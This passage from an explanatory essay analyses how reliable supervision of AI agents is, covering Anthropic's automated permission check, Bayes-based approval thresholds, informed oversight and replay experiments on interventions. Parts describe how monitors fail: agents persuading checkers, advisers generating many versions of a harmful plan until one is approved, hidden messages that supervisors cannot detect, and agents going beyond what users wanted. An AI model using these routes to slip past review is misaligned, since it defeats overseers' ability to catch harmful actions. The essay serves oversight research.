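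In the programming study, participants saw how their solutions had performed after the first three tasks. In the next three, they chose better tests and understood the results better, but they didn't check more often. The study had no comparison group without feedback, so some of the improvement may have come from practice.

An obvious failure may also make people more careful for a short time. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults when the task just before had contained an obvious one, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came between the two. Those 11 cases came from six people. Over the whole study, participants did no better after an obvious failure than before one.

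**Automated checks that escalate.** The largest gain in the table came from having an automated check make most of the decisions instead of the person. Anthropic describes an earlier version of its check, in which Claude Code can read files and edit those inside the project without being checked, since users can review the edits later. A separate Claude model quickly judges riskier actions, erring towards blocking, and then reasons more carefully about any it has flagged.

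The checking model receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its commands. This prevents the agent from persuading it to make a bad decision. When Anthropic included the explanations and results, the check became less accurate.

The check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's employees. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, though with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. All 52 had been noticed by employees or found in later reviews, so they may be easier to recognise than cases nobody noticed. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checking model identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to.

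Although the quick decision alone missed only 6.6% of the 52 cases, it blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions. Adding the slower reasoning removed most of these false alarms but let more harmful actions through. That may suit someone editing a website, but a firm whose agent makes large payments might prefer to use the stricter quick decision alone.

Evidence from real use also favours the automated check, though less clearly. Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged between May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users weren't randomly assigned to the two modes, so the groups may have been doing different work. Another limitation is that an AI model graded the harm. The agent and the check are also both Claude models, so they may share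 some blind spots, as the weak and strong AI graders did in the rubric experiments.

When the check blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way to do the task or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for permission. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to important systems themselves.

Escalation should help if people miss dangerous actions because they see too many harmless ones. A request that follows several blocks is also a warning. But people might pay less attention if they assume the check has already stopped anything dangerous. None of these studies measured how well people judge escalated requests. Anthropic could test this by planting dangerous commands among them, as it did among ordinary requests.

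## When is a supervisor's approval reliable enough to act on?

A supervisor who misses some harmful actions may be reliable enough to approve calendar changes but not bank transfers. How reliable they need to be depends on how much a sound action would help and how much damage a harmful one would do.

Let B be the benefit of a sound action, L the loss from a harmful one, and p the chance that an action is harmful. If refusing costs nothing, approving is worth (1 − p)B − pL on average. This is more than zero only if

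p < B ÷ (B + L)

Suppose an AI agent pays invoices. A correct payment saves £10 of staff time, and a payment to a fraudster loses £2,000, so the loss L is 200 times the benefit B. The firm should approve a payment only if the chance of fraud is below 1 ÷ 201, or about 0.5%. If refusing a genuine invoice also costs a £10 late fee, the threshold rises to about 1%.

As the possible loss grows, the threshold falls towards zero, and it becomes impractical to show from experience that approvals are safe enough. To be 95% confident that fewer than 0.5% of approved payments are fraudulent, the firm would need to see about 600 approved payments in a row with no fraud. For a threshold of one in a million, it would need about three million.

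### How much an approval reduces the risk

Bayes' rule gives the chance that an approved action is harmful:

h(1 − c) ÷ [h(1 − c) + (1 − h)(1 − f)]

Here h is the share of proposals that are harmful, c is the catch rate and f is the false-alarm rate. In Anthropic's test with planted commands, people caught 13.6% of them and an automated check caught 89%. The test doesn't provide h or f, so I assume that 0.1% of proposals are harmful and that both reviewers have a false-alarm rate of 3%. The 3% is a guess based on Anthropic's report that users reject 3% of permission requests, which would be close to their false-alarm rate if nearly all requests were harmless.

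The person's approval lowers the risk from 0.1% to 0.09% (0.000864 ÷ (0.000864 + 0.96903)), while the automated check's approval lowers it to about 0.01%.

Both figures are below the 0.5% threshold, but so was the risk before anyone reviewed the action. The person's refusals don't help either, because an action they refuse has only a 0.45% chance of being harmful, which is still below the threshold. Under these assumptions, the firm would do slightly better to approve everything than to follow the person's verdicts. An action the automated check refuses has a 2.9% chance of being harmful, so that refusal is worth following.

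The result changes if harmful actions are more common:

| Share of proposals that are harmful | Risk after the person approves | Risk after the check approves |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1% | 0.09% | 0.01% |
| 1% | 0.89% | 0.11% |
| 10% | 9.0% | 1.2% |

When 1% of actions are harmful, a reviewer has to catch at least 52% of them for the firm to be able to act on an approval. When 10% are harmful, even the automated check isn't reliable enough.

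A reviewer's catch rate also varies with the requests and actions it reviews. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test on deliberately ambiguous requests, found a miss rate significantly higher than the 17% Anthropic had reported for an earlier version of its check, particularly because the check didn't monitor file edits. A firm should therefore measure catch rates on the kinds of action its own agents take.

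### Shared mistakes and plans chosen to pass

A second reviewer helps only with the harmful actions that the first one misses. In Anthropic's test, the automated check missed 116 dangerous commands, and the human testers caught six of these, or 5%. At their overall catch rate of 13.6%, they would have caught about 16 if their mistakes had been unrelated to the check's. Whatever caused the check to miss these commands may also have made them hard for the testers to recognise. Someone calculating the risk that remains after both approvals should therefore use 5% as the testers' catch rate.

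A second reviewer also adds false alarms. If each of two reviewers refuses 3% of sound actions and their errors are unrelated, requiring both to approve would block about 6% of them.

When the reviewers are AI models, choosing one from a different developer may help more than choosing a stronger one. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) tested how well one model could detect another's wrong answers. On MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, pairs of similar-sized models from different families did best, and a stronger checker brought no clear benefit. On TriviaQA, where models answer factual questions without answer options, a stronger checker did help. Judging a launch plan is more like answering an open question than a multiple-choice one, so a reviewer from a different developer might not be enough if it is as weak as the model it checks.

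An adviser can also search for a proposal that the supervisor will approve. Suppose it writes ten versions of a harmful plan, and each has an independent 89% chance of being refused. The chance that all ten are refused is 0.89 to the power 10, or 31%, so the adviser has a 69% chance of finding a version that is approved. If 0.1% of plans start out harmful, this search raises the risk that an approved plan is harmful from 0.01% to 0.07%. The versions would probably share some weaknesses, which would make the search less successful, but an adviser can write far more than ten.

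Training an adviser on approval is a similar search, though no one plans it, and it can teach the adviser to exaggerate its confidence. A supervisor's catch rate on ordinary proposals may therefore overstate their catch rate on proposals from such an adviser.

### What the supervisor has to know

Paul Christiano wrote about this problem in 2016 under the names "adequate oversight" and "informed oversight". Oversight is adequate, roughly, if the supervisor's scores give the adviser an incentive to do what the supervisor wants as well as it can. Informed oversight is the problem of giving the supervisor enough of the adviser's knowledge to produce such scores.

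jessicat (2016), in *Informed oversight*, a wiki entry on Christiano's idea, states the condition more precisely. The supervisor's score has to be an "efficient" estimate of the action's value relative to the adviser, which means that the adviser can't see a mistake in the score that it could exploit. A supervisor can fail this test even if they are more intelligent than the adviser, because the adviser may have had thoughts while choosing the action that the supervisor didn't have.

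In one of the entry's examples, the adviser solves a whole Sudoku grid but hands over only some of the numbers. The supervisor wants numbers that belong to a full solution, but can't tell whether these do. They can work out solutions of their own, but most won't match the adviser's numbers. In another example, a picture of a cat might contain a hidden message. A supervisor who can't detect such messages has to give pictures with and without them the same score, so training can't discourage the messages.

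MIRI's 2016 talk *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* describes the same difficulty with AI-written stories. A weak system might copy passages from other writers, and detecting this could require searching a much larger set of texts than the system used. Hiding a message in a story can also take far less computing power than finding it.

Two remedies follow from these examples. The supervisor could examine the adviser's thinking as well as its answer, but they would have to understand something about how the adviser works. Or developers could train the adviser to write a report that helps the supervisor judge the answer. In the Sudoku case, the report is the completed grid, and judging the answer is no longer difficult. For a product launch, the report might include the suppliers that the adviser considered and rejected. But no report could settle what demand will be as completely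 as the grid settles the puzzle.

### Is it easier to judge a plan than to make one?

Many proposals for supervising AI assume that a supervisor's approval is reliable enough to act on. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Wei describes tasks that are easier to check than to do. Solving a Sudoku puzzle means trying many candidates, while checking a finished grid is trivial. Instagram took engineers years to build, but checking that the site works is quick.

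In a talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the safety researcher Jan Leike concedes that people are poor at finding subtle bugs in a large program. But if a second model points to a possible bug, deciding whether it is real is much easier than finding it. The supervisor then has to check one claim instead of the whole program.

The main objection is that these examples are unusually easy to check. Puzzles tend to come from a class of problems that mathematicians define by how quickly a proposed solution can be verified. A visitor can see that a website loads but not that it has no security holes. A programmer can also stick to methods they understand, whereas a reviewer has to understand whatever methods the programmer chose.

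*Ascertaining Learning* (2026), a paper about university mathematics, similarly distinguishes problems that have a "bounded check", such as substituting a solution back into an equation, from those that don't. When a bounded check exists, checking the work takes less effort than producing it, but checking a research-level proof requires much of the knowledge needed to write one. The paper argues that AI is most useful on problems with no bounded check, so people are most tempted to trust it where its errors are hardest to see. It adds that studying with AI is unlikely to build the competence needed to oversee it.

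According to the survey *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), AI systems are better at producing research ideas, code and papers than at verifying that this work is scientifically sound, and fluent writing can conceal weak reasoning. *The Verification Horizon*, a paper on AI agents that write code, also calls verification the harder problem.

The reliability of a supervisor's approval depends on the amount of work to review as well as its difficulty. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) points out that rules such as the EU's AI Act assume that reviewers can scrutinise what they approve, however much there is. The paper cites a study of more than two million scientific preprints in which researchers who adopted language models produced 24% to 89% more. A reviewer with 89% more work and no extra time could spend only about half as long on each item.

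A supervisor can refuse a plan they can't check and ask for a version they can. This makes judging easier than planning in more cases, but it also means rejecting some good plans that nobody can explain. It doesn't help when a plan seems easy to check but has a hidden fault, because the supervisor won't know to refuse it. How often the supervisor misses the most harmful faults therefore matters more than whether judging is easier on average.

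### Learning from a supervisor who is mistaken

When developers use approval for training, they can still learn what a supervisor values from a mistaken verdict if they know what the supervisor believed. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, give the example of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. People watching a video sometimes gave positive feedback because they thought the hand had grasped the ball, when it was only in front of the ball. A developer who knew this could conclude that people value grasping, and could then reward the hand for actually grasping the ball.

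The theory describes behaviour as a list of features, such as whether a program works and whether it has a security hole. Each feature has a strength and a worth to the supervisor, so

true value = Σ (actual strength of each feature × its worth)

feedback = Σ (strength the supervisor believes × its worth)

If developers know the supervisor's beliefs, they can use the feedback to work out what each feature is worth, then apply those values to what really happened.

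Suppose a supervisor gives a program a score of 1. She believes it works and has no security hole, but she has missed one. Her score shows that a working program is worth 1 to her, but not how she values security holes, because she didn't think there was one. A developer could even conclude that she likes security holes, and an AI system trained on that conclusion would write unsafe code.

Now suppose she sees a second working program, notices a security hole in it and gives it −4. The developer can infer that a hole is worth −4 − 1 = −5. The first program's true value is therefore 1 − 5 = −4, although she still thinks it deserves a 1.

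Lang and Forré prove a general version of this result. The feedback identifies the supervisor's values if her beliefs about the examples, added and subtracted in the right proportions, can reproduce the actual features of anything the AI might do. Otherwise, different sets of values may fit the same feedback. Rating one program whose hole she notices would help, while rating more programs whose holes she misses would not. Prior knowledge can also make up for some missing feedback. In another example, a child rates stories for four features. If developers already know that the child likes scary stories exactly as much as they dislike moral lessons, three ratings are enough instead of four.

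The main difficulty is knowing what the supervisor believes. In the example, the developer has to know that she missed the first hole, and a developer who knew that could tell her. Lang and Forré relax this requirement by showing that a broader model of her beliefs is enough if it can represent the true one and leaves no ambiguity of its own. They suggest building this broader model from the internal representations of a large AI model, but they call the proposal preliminary, and the work is theoretical.

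The method can't undo an action that a supervisor has already approved, so the money may be gone by the time someone reinterprets the verdict. But if a firm knows that its supervisor can't spot security holes, it can still send every program to someone who can spot them before anyone runs it.

### Trials, delays and staged releases

A supervisor who doubts a plan often has options besides approving or refusing it, such as making the action reversible. If the firm holds each invoice payment for two days and recovers 90% of the fraudulent ones, its average loss per fraud falls from £2,000 to £200. The threshold for approval rises from 0.5% to 10 ÷ 210 = 4.8%, so the firm can act on the approval of a much less reliable supervisor.

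Launching an appliance in one city might bring a tenth of the profit or a tenth of the loss, so the threshold for acting on a supervisor's approval stays the same. A small trial still helps because the firm can't lose everything at once and learns something before it risks the rest.

The appliance launch described earlier had a 60% chance of making £150,000 and a 40% chance of losing £150,000. Suppose the uncertainty is now about how many customers will return the product. Launching at once would make (0.6 × £150,000) − (0.4 × £150,000) = £30,000 on average.

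The firm could instead run a £15,000 trial that is right 80% of the time, and launch only if the result is good. The chance that the product is good and passes is 0.6 × 0.8 = 48%, and the chance that it is bad and passes is 0.4 × 0.2 = 8%. Before the cost of the trial, this plan is worth (0.48 × £150,000) − (0.08 × £150,000) = £60,000. That is £30,000 more than launching without a trial, so the firm gains £15,000 after paying for it.

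If waiting for the result would cost more than that £15,000, perhaps because a rival would launch first, the firm should go ahead without the trial. It should also skip a trial that gives the right answer only 55% of the time, because the product would still be worth launching on average after a bad result, so the firm would go ahead whatever the trial showed. Information has no value to a supervisor who would make the same decision either way. The reviewer who caught 13.6% of dangerous commands had the same problem.

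In a staged release, the firm sells to a few customers, then more, and stops if something goes wrong. Each stage has to be large enough to reveal the harm. If a fault injures 1 customer in 1,000, a first stage of 100 customers has a 10% chance of revealing it. With 3,000 customers the chance is 95%, but by then about three people will have been hurt. Staging suits faults that are common or mild, but safety tests before the first sale are better for rare and serious ones.

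### Measuring whether stepping in was right

A supervisor who stops an action usually never learns what it would have done. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) measures what stopped actions would have done in a simulated online shop, where AI agents issue refunds, cancel orders, correct stock records and email customers. The simulation is deterministic, so the researchers can restore it to the exact state before any step.

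Researchers replace one of the agent's actions with the supervisor's choice and let the same agent continue on its own five times. As a control, they restore the same state, repeat the agent's original action and let the agent continue another five times. The effect of stepping in is the difference between the two success rates.

Without the control, a supervisor would get credit when an agent recovers by luck on a second attempt. When the researchers restarted failed runs at random steps without changing anything, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded.

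In one failed run, several models proposed sending a corrected email to the customer. The agent succeeded in all five continuations after the corrected email, compared with one in five after its original email. Another model proposed changing the amount of an earlier refund. The agent failed in all five continuations after that change, but succeeded in three out of five when it repeated the original refund.

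Those models had been told that the run had failed. To test live supervision, Canale and Soulis showed five AI supervisors 87 recorded runs, 62 heading for failure and 25 for success, without revealing which were which. Before each irreversible action, a supervisor could let the action proceed or replace it, but it could replace only one action per run. Each replacement took 5 points off the supervisor's score.

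The supervisors stepped in on at least 59 of the 62 failing runs (95%), but their interventions raised the agents' success rate on those runs by only 31 to 46 points. Noticing that a run was in trouble was much easier than choosing an action that fixed it. The supervisors also interrupted 1 to 8 of the 25 good runs, which made almost no difference to the results apart from the penalty for interrupting. After that penalty, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the largest gain, 29.1 points per run. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a small model that anyone can download, gained 27.5 points, too small a difference to tell which supervisor is better.

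OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol was among the best models at repairing failures afterwards but was the worst live supervisor. On the same 62 runs, its live interventions gained 14.5 fewer points than its later corrections. It tended to step in early and make the agent read a document or an order, which left the agent free to repeat its mistake later. The other three models tested in both roles showed no clear gap between them. A firm choosing an AI supervisor should therefore test it on live decisions rather than on how well it explains past failures.

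In the experiment, 71% of runs were going to fail, which is unlike normal work. Gemini intervened in 2 of the 25 runs that would have succeeded, a false-alarm rate of 8%. If only 1% of runs were going to fail, and its detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same, about nine in ten of its interventions would interrupt a run that would have succeeded. The agents were small models making unintentional mistakes, and the supervisors were AI systems, so the experiment doesn't measure how well people would stop an agent that was trying to deceive them.

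Firms can use the same method wherever they can restore a copy of their system. They could replay samples of the actions a supervisor approved and refused, and count how many in each group would have done harm. The Bayes calculation could then use measured base and false-alarm rates instead of assumed ones. Firms can't replay a product launch, so they have to estimate those rates from trials and the records of similar launches.
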